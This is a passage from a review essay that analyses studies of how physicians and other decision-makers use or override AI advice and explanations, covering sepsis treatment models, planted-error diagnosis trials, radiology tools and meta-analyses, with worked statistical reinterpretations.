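The rise in the second row could be due to chance, but the two changes differed significantly from each other. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were also optimal far more often than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted poor advice selectively, probably because a surprising recommendation made them reconsider the patient.

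However, both changes in the table could occur even if physicians didn't recognise poor advice. Suppose every physician moved one step towards the recommendation, whatever its quality. With good advice, nearly half would start next to the recommended treatment and move onto it, so fewer would end up next to it. With poor advice, more would start further away, and one step could bring them next to it.

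Moving partway toward the model's recommendation can still improve a decision. Suppose the best treatment includes one vasopressor, the physician plans to give several, and the model recommends none. A physician who compromises on one gets it right without knowing whether either answer was wrong. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, which has no answer in between. But if several vasopressors were best, the same compromise would replace a right decision with a wrong one. Partial movement helps when the physician and the model err in opposite directions, and six patients are too few to show how often that happens.

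The comments give little evidence that advice made physicians reconsider. Of the 158 physicians who commented, seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation.

Physicians were less selective with the two lists. Those who saw options to consider chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. When the list of options to avoid contained good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%. Several physicians also disliked having to choose between the AI's suggestions, and one wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Leaving the choice open evidently didn't make physicians more critical of the listed options, and the radiologists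 who saw five possible diagnoses had a similar problem.

### Planted errors and a warning

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into a language model's advice, so they could choose exactly where the errors would appear, which wasn't possible with the sepsis model's naturally occurring errors. Their first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

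Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians; for the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the physician had received. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

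These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the planted errors caused no loss in the other three, the adjusted loss in the cases where the advice differed was about 28 points.

Part of that loss may come from the absence of correct advice rather than from over-reliance, because some physicians would have missed the diagnosis without AI too. Only a group without AI could separate this effect from the harm done by flawed advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped physicians resist errors, because every participant had taken it.

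Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. This time, all 72 physicians, again trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained planted errors. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

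Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups faced the same errors, so this comparison avoids the ambiguity of the first trial. But the abstract doesn't report separate effects for wrong and correct advice.

That leaves open whether the warnings helped physicians tell wrong advice from correct advice. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, physicians could have scored 15 points higher on the cases with wrong advice and the same on the rest. They could also have scored 25 points higher with wrong advice and 10 points lower with correct advice, because the warnings made them doubt all of it. In a hospital where the advice was wrong in one case in ten instead of one in two, the first pattern would still raise the average score by 1.5 points, but the second would lower it by 6.5.

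The traffic light has an advantage over an explanation that ChatGPT writes for its own answer, because the light's colour depends on other models, which may disagree when ChatGPT is wrong.

But a warning, like an odd-looking explanation, is weaker evidence of an error when errors are rarer. Suppose a red light appears beside 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, a recommendation with a red light has an 80% chance of being wrong. When one in ten is wrong, that chance is only 31%, so a physician who rejected every recommendation with a red light would usually reject a correct one.

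Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch, because there is no particular reason for those models to make the same mistake that a researcher inserted by hand. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from gaps or ambiguities that also cause errors in other language models. The trial's results on warnings are encouraging, but its planted errors were also frequent, and its results can't show whether the case-by-case ratings were needed or the benchmark figure alone would have been enough.

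### Reference images as a second check

A warning prompts a physician to look again but doesn't show what to look for. To give physicians something to check against, Solomon and colleagues showed them the four comparison X-rays described earlier. They call the method two-factor retrieval because the system must retrieve images that really show the disease it has predicted, and the physician must correctly judge whether the patient's image matches them.

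The experiment also included heat maps and images without AI support. The last column below combines the published figures, using the fact that the model was right on two-thirds of the images.

| | Physicians right when the model was right | Physicians right when the model was wrong | All images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
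| Diagnosis and four comparison images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% for two-factor retrieval, but that figure matches the accuracy only on images the model diagnosed correctly. Accuracy across all images was about 55%, three percentage points higher than with the diagnosis alone. The heat maps had no measurable benefit, unlike the annotations in the head CT trial.

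Physicians were about as accurate with AI as without it on images the model got wrong. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians fall back on their own expertise in these cases, but the figures don't establish this. The physicians' unaided accuracy on those images was so low that it had little room to fall, as with the primary care physicians in the skin study.

The paper's most promising result is that when physicians reported low confidence, they were right about 30% of the time with the comparison images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with heat maps. Solomon and colleagues think the images remind physicians what a disease looks like when they don't remember it well. However, physicians rated their confidence after seeing the AI's output. If the images reassured some physicians and unsettled others, the low-confidence group would contain different cases in each format, and its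 accuracy could differ even if the images helped nobody. Each format also had only 207 readings, and only some of those were low-confidence.

Radiologists also appeared to benefit more from comparison images than from heat maps. When the model was right, they chose the correct diagnosis 65% of the time with comparison images, 60% with the model's diagnosis alone and 50% with heat maps. Each figure comes from about 50 readings, so even the 15-point gap could be due to chance.

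The system selects the comparison images by the predicted disease, so they look equally typical of that disease whether or not the patient has it. A larger experiment wouldn't remove this limitation. Images of the next most likely disease might make a wrong diagnosis easier to spot. The strep throat experiment included such a contrast, but it had no wrong predictions, so it couldn't test whether this helps.

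### Separate verdicts from each kind of data

Some medical models combine different kinds of data, such as a scan and blood results, into one prediction. A clinician might look at a case more closely if they knew that the scan alone pointed to cancer and the blood results alone did not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea with used cars rather than patients.

Its 240 participants were adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars. None were clinicians, and the researchers excluded professional car dealers and appraisers. Each participant saw photographs and specifications for 16 cars and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. They received advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars by design. One group saw only its overall verdict, while the other also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications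 alone. Half of each group also received written explanations.

Across the experiment, participants overrode the overall verdict in 30.5% of trials. In 20.8 points of these, the verdict was correct, and in only 9.7 points was it wrong. Fewer than a third of the overrides were therefore right. The middle columns and the last column below are calculated from the published shares of all trials:

| | Right decisions | Overrode correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Share of overrides that were right |
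|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 32% | 44% | 31% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 28% | 36% | 30% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| All verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 23% | 35% | 34% |

The paper concludes that the formats changed how often participants followed the AI, with no sign that participants got better at telling when it was right. Between the simplest and the richest format, participants followed correct advice 9.6 points more often and rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. These two changes would be equal if participants had become more likely to agree with the AI by the same amount whether or not it was right. Accuracy still rose because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. A statistical test also found no difference between the effect of separate verdicts on following correct advice and on following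 wrong advice.

The last column gives no good reason to reject the paper's conclusion. With the richest format, 34% of overrides were right, slightly more than the 31% that would have been right if overrides had been cancelled at random, but the difference is smaller than its standard error. Participants in every group also did worse than they would have by accepting all the advice.

The separate verdicts agreed for half the cars and conflicted for the other half. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both halves, which made agreement useless as a sign of accuracy. Participants treated it as confirmation all the same:

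| | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed, participants couldn't see this | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agreed, participants could see this | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflicted, participants couldn't see this | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts conflicted, participants could see this | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants caught fewer errors when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, and seeing a conflict did not help them catch more. The paper suggests that they may have mistaken the verdicts for independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could reflect the same false assumption. A green traffic light based on several language models could mislead physicians for a similar reason if the models make the same mistakes.

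The design can't show how people would respond if conflict did predict errors, as it may in a real medical system. Participants also never learned whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't have discovered such a connection. A radiologist might use a conflict better than a car buyer, because they can examine the scan and judge whether the model has misread it, but the experiment doesn't support assuming that they would. Its wrong advice also came from only 16 cars.

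### Learning from the model's record

The formats described so far mostly give clinicians more information about the present case. Another approach is to tell them how the model has performed before. Clinicians can use an overall accuracy figure to judge roughly how often to follow the model, but not for which patients.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of ordinary patients and 50% of unusual ones, and a quarter of patients are unusual. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A clinician who is right 70% of the time with both groups, and knows only the overall figure, does best by always following the model, which gives 80% right decisions. If the clinician knows the figure for each group, they can follow the model for ordinary patients and their own judgement for unusual ones:

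$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.7=0.85$$

The prostate radiologists saw only overall performance figures, which didn't measurably help them. More specific figures could help, because in the sepsis records the model outperformed doctors on average but not with two groups of complex patients. Sivaraman and colleagues propose flagging such cases on screen, but their experiment didn't include a flag.

Clinicians might also learn a model's weaknesses by seeing their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. They were recruited online and asked to confirm that they worked as doctors. Each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, without explanation. After deciding whether to give a patient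 the drug, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

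| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (105 physicians): share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment (118 physicians): share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive and believed that it worked better for them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug had a considerable effect. In the first experiment, the only one that measured attitudes to AI, neither a positive attitude nor the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability measurably affected how often they gave the drug.

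When physicians followed the AI's labels, the evidence became harder to interpret. Physicians in the first experiment treated fewer of the patients labeled low-sensitivity, so about 48% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 65% of the others (calculated from the treatment and recovery rates). A physician who just counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right, even though the labels had caused the difference by changing who was treated. The physician could see the error only by comparing treated patients across the two groups.

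In the second experiment, recovery rates were the same under both labels, so this explanation doesn't work there. Physicians seem to have paid too little attention to untreated patients. When patients were labeled highly sensitive, the average physician left only six or seven of 30 untreated, and so had little chance to notice that patients recovered just as often without the drug. Across both labels, though, physicians saw about 25 untreated patients and 35 treated ones, enough to cast doubt on a large benefit. The effectiveness ratings for highly sensitive patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Perhaps many physicians reported how often patients seemed to recover after taking the drug, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

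Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of members of the public. They accept that deferring to a classification can be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease, and that physicians may have assumed somebody had validated the system. A doctor on a ward knows far more about each patient, but sees outcomes later and less clearly than these physicians did, and usually treats each patient only one way. To discover a model's errors from outcomes, clinicians need to depart from its advice often enough to see what happens, or someone else has to make the comparison for them.

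## What deployed systems, interviews and pooled reviews add

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation appeared beside the prediction whether or not the clinician wanted it. In a clinic, staff may have to click to see it, and may often not bother. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina to try a prototype. Four were physicians, and the others included nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype rates a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment stops controlling the virus, and a separate view lists the features of the patient's record that influenced the rating. The patients were hypothetical, and the ratings were illustrations, not live predictions.

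One participant said they would open that view only when the rating conflicted with their own impression of the patient. If the two matched, they said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation". Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern but quote only this participant to support it.

The habit would save a lot of reading. Take the clinician and model from the earlier example, who are right 75% and 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and whose errors are independent:

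| | Patients in 1,000 | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model disagree | 350 | 150 (43%) |
| Clinician and model agree | 650 | 50 (8%) |

A clinician who opens explanations only after disagreeing with the model reads about a third of them, but that third covers three-quarters of the model's errors. This approach can't help the 50 patients about whom the clinician and the model are both wrong, because there is no disagreement to prompt the clinician to open the explanation.

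In practice there are probably more shared errors than this, since a faint fracture is hard for both a doctor and a model to detect. In the CORA study, physicians shared nearly half of the model's errors at first and corrected none of them, even though they had to rate the sources every time. Clinicians who open every explanation may still correct few of the shared errors.

Clinicians who read an explanation only after disagreeing with a prediction may also be looking for reasons to dismiss it, which makes confirmation bias more likely. To judge the prediction fairly, they need details that the prototype didn't always give. The same participant asked how old the record of a patient's injection drug use was. If a patient stopped injecting years ago and the model still counts it, a clinician has good reason to doubt the rating, but can't tell this from a list of factors without dates.

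Two other participants wanted to see how much each factor contributed to the prediction so that they could act on those factors, for example by asking a social worker to find housing for a homeless patient. This is a different use of an explanation, and it is risky because a factor that raises the prediction may not cause the predicted outcome.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases, and the researchers conclude that explanations matter less as users get to know a tool. If so, experiments with first-time users may overstate how closely clinicians would read explanations after a year of using a tool.

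The interviewers also showed participants alerts for which two explanation methods gave different factors, or the same factors in a different order. This didn't worry participants much as long as the alert was accurate, and every alert they saw was. But clinicians at the bedside don't know in advance whether an alert is accurate, and a conflict between two explanations suggests that at least one is wrong about which factors produced the alert.

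### Doctors thinking aloud

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to talk through how they would treat four past patients with sepsis. The clinicians received advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that groups similar patients and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each group.

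Each clinician decided on one patient without AI and one with a recommendation alone. For the third patient, a chart also showed which measurements had placed the patient in the group. For the fourth, the recommendation came with a ranking of five treatments and how often past clinicians had chosen each. The researchers sorted the clinicians by how they used the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
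|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never influenced their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They adopted some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They took it whole or rejected it whole |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

The clinicians found the AI more useful with the chart than without an explanation, and said it increased their confidence more, but their decisions hardly changed. They chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whatever explanation they saw, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the recommendation. Each rate is based on only 24 decisions and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Nobody knows which treatments were best, so we also can't tell which rejections of the AI's recommendations were helpful and which were harmful.

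The transcripts do show some of the clinicians' reasons. One clinician rejected a recommendation to start fluids instead of a vasopressor because they couldn't see why low blood urea would support it. But the chart, like the explanations in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, showed only why the model had put the patient in a particular group, not why it recommended fluids for that group. A clinician who doesn't know this may reject good advice because the explanation seems to make no sense.

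Another clinician had planned to restart a vasopressor but chose fluids after seeing that few past clinicians had restarted one. The change may have been wise, but what colleagues usually do isn't always best, and a third participant was suspicious of such figures for this reason.

Departures are harder to count when clinicians follow only part of the advice. In 14 of the 36 decisions made by the "negotiate" group, the clinician followed the advice on fluids or vasopressors but not both. A study that counts only full matches as agreement would record these decisions as departures, like the neighbouring treatments in the later sepsis experiment.

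Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside. One would respond to a disagreement about fluids by raising the patient's legs and doing an ultrasound scan to judge how much fluid the patient needed. Participants in a vignette study can't gather this information. On a ward, an explanation could prevent an error by prompting a quick test, even if the clinician couldn't tell from the explanation whether the prediction was right.

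In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use AI information in their reasoning. They joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex sepsis patients, with AI support for three of them. The screens showed different combinations of eight kinds of information, such as the patient's risk of dying, the treatments that similar patients had received and a recommended plan.

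The researchers identified eleven ways in which this information influenced the physicians. In some cases it led them to consider a new option. For one patient, diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, appeared on every AI screen. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them, while only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. In other cases the information confirmed a physician's existing plan, or led the physician to explain why they rejected the information.

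Physicians rarely accepted AI information that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after it had led them to see the case differently. This change of view could be insight or rationalisation. One physician, surprised to read that a patient would probably do best without fluids or vasopressors, then realised that the sedative propofol might be causing the low blood pressure, which a doctor on the ward could check. Other physicians also followed surprising recommendations after thinking of justifications for them, but people can invent justifications for wrong recommendations too.

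One of the more promising kinds of information was a list of what was unusual about the patient. Explanations usually list what supports the model's answer, but this list showed how the patient differed from the 100 most similar patients in the data, and so where comparing them might be misleading, as it is for Meehl's man with the broken leg.

For one patient, the list included a history of heart-valve disease, although according to the case notes a recent scan had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for other signs of heart trouble and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid, contrary to what the AI would have suggested. A list of features that the patient shared with similar patients did not visibly influence anyone. This is weak evidence because it comes from five physicians and one patient, and nobody knows whether more fluid was the better choice.

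### Tools in daily use

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian) surveyed 65 radiologists in a network that reads scans remotely. In their routine work, they could see where an FDA-cleared tool had marked suspected bleeding on head CT scans. Thirty-three (51%) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, and two (3%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

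This could be good judgement rather than stubbornness if most of the tool's alarms are false. Only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false alarms when bleeds are rare. If 5% of scans show a bleed, and the tool is right about 90% of scans with a bleed and 90% of scans without one, it will correctly flag 45 scans in 1,000 and wrongly flag 95. About two-thirds of its alarms are then false, so a radiologist who rejects most of its alarms after checking the scans may well be right.

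The survey can't show whether they were, because it recorded opinions instead of decisions. It does reveal pressures that most experiments leave out. A third of the radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool, which gives them a reason to follow an alarm they think is false. Nearly as many said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. Only four said they looked less thoroughly at scans the tool had marked negative, but people may not notice or admit doing this. Looking less thoroughly would matter most when the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed.

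Hospital logs record actual decisions but seldom show which were right. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes MedGuard, a machine-learning system that checks prescriptions against patients' diagnoses. It gave alerts for about 10,000 of 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%), and clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the over 4,000 alerts they didn't accept were false.

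Accepting an alert could mean that the doctor changed an inappropriate prescription, or only that they added a missing diagnosis to the record. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts from older rule-based systems, so MedGuard has a comparatively high acceptance rate. However, that could result from better alerts or from clinicians checking less.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites trials of two deployed tools, one for preventing blood clots in children in hospital and one for emergency triage. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change. The unchanged outcomes don't show whether the clinicians or the tools were right, because even good advice can't change outcomes if clinicians reject it whenever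 they disagree.

None of these studies compares clinicians who saw explanations with clinicians who didn't, or decisions before and after a hospital added explanations to a tool. We know of no study of a deployed tool that isolates the effect of explanations on how often clinicians are right when they disagree with its predictions.

### The treatment that nobody gave

Better logs would solve only part of the problem, because a patient's outcome may not show whether the doctor was right to reject an alert. Suppose the doctor who attributes a patient's high lactate to a convulsion rejects the sepsis alert and withholds antibiotics. If the patient recovers, there may have been no infection, or the patient may have had one and been lucky. If the patient dies, antibiotics might have saved them or made no difference.

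Statisticians write $Y(1)$ for a patient's outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without it. Whether the doctor was right to withhold antibiotics depends on which outcome is better, but the hospital sees only $Y(0)$. If the doctor follows the alert and treats, the hospital sees only $Y(1)$, and a patient who recovers may not have needed the treatment. The selective-outcome problem is that the clinician's decision determines which outcome anyone can observe.

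*Postimplementation Evaluation in Assisted Living Facilities of an eHealth Medical Device* reports on a device that predicts emergency hospital admissions so that staff can prevent them. The device gave 92 alerts, and 29 were followed by an emergency admission within 14 days. Each of the other 63 could have been a false alarm or a correct warning that led staff to prevent an admission. The share of alerts that were correct could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 100%.

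Comparing patients whose doctors followed an alert with patients whose doctors rejected it doesn't show whether the doctors were right. Doctors are more likely to follow an alert when the patient looks very ill, so more of those patients may die even if following the alert was right.

Researchers can partly fill the gap with the records of other patients. Sivaraman and colleagues did this to estimate how patients would fare if doctors always followed the AI Clinician. They averaged the outcomes of past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors had happened to treat them as the model would have:

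$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the outcome for patient $i$, scored from −100 for death to 100 for survival, and $w_i$ is larger the more closely the patient's treatment matched the model's recommendations. If the treatment of ten patients matched perfectly, the treatment of the others didn't match at all, and nine of the ten survived, the estimate would be (900 − 100) / 10 = 80. The actual estimate for the AI Clinician was 83.8.

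A hospital could use a similar method to estimate what would have happened if a doctor had followed an alert they rejected, by looking at similar patients whose doctors followed the alert. But this works only if the record contains everything important that influenced the doctors' choices, and the best reasons to disagree with a prediction are often not recorded. If nobody recorded the convulsion, the method would compare this patient with others whose lactate was high because of an infection. Treatment helped those patients, so the doctor's sound decision would look like a mistake.

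The problem is smaller for diagnoses, because the radiologist's decision doesn't change whether there is a bleed on the scan, and a panel of experts can read the scan again later. In routine care, though, hospitals don't check every decision equally. If a radiologist accepts a false alarm, a follow-up scan may soon expose the mistake, but if the radiologist rejects a correct alarm, there may be no second scan unless the patient gets worse. Routine records can therefore miss cases where radiologists were wrong to reject the AI's prediction, while catching cases where they relied on it too much.

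### What the pooled studies show

Jackson and colleagues searched for studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 that had at least 30 health professionals and examined what influences their use of AI. They found 45, only two of which took place in real clinical settings. Thirteen of the 45 analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, and only two directly measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice.

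A different but overlapping set of thirteen studies tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations tended to lower clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong. The review's references show that two of those three are also among the five that found an overall improvement. These two resemble explanation A in the invented example.

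Counting studies doesn't show how large an effect is, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. If explanations had the same modest benefit everywhere, and each study had a 40% chance of detecting it, about five of the 13 would report an improvement, which matches the actual count. But hardly any would find harm, and two did, so the effect probably varies with the task, the explanation or the clinicians.

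According to the review's abstract, explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI, but the results of the individual studies were mixed. Among ten studies of attitudes such as trust, explanations improved attitudes in four, worsened them in three and had no effect in three. In two of the three studies where attitudes worsened, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so trust should have fallen.

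Jackson and colleagues also take some encouragement from two studies in which clinicians agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones. Clinicians can show this pattern without considering the recommendations at all, so it doesn't show that they judged them well. A clinician who ignores the AI and is right in 75% of yes-or-no cases, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, will agree with 75% of its correct predictions and 25% of its wrong ones.

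In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) averaged the results of many experiments to estimate the size of the effect of explanations. They called their synthesis initial and asked for research into what caused the results.

A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people whose AI support included explanations performed better on average than people with no support, but that explanations added little to the gain from the AI's output alone. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) also concluded that explanations weren't the decisive cause of the gain, but it is an earlier version of the same analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

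The small added gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias (flaws in design or reporting that could distort the results) tended to report larger improvements. The type of explanation made no significant difference. This doesn't support the expectation that lists of factors work better than heat maps, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

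A small average gain can also hide gains and losses that nearly cancel out, as in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Few participants in the research behind these averages are clinicians. Jackson and colleagues note that relatively little of the work on explanations and similar aids has studied medical decisions, and most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. A novice judging whether a hotel review is fake has little information that the model lacks, unlike a doctor who has just examined the patient.
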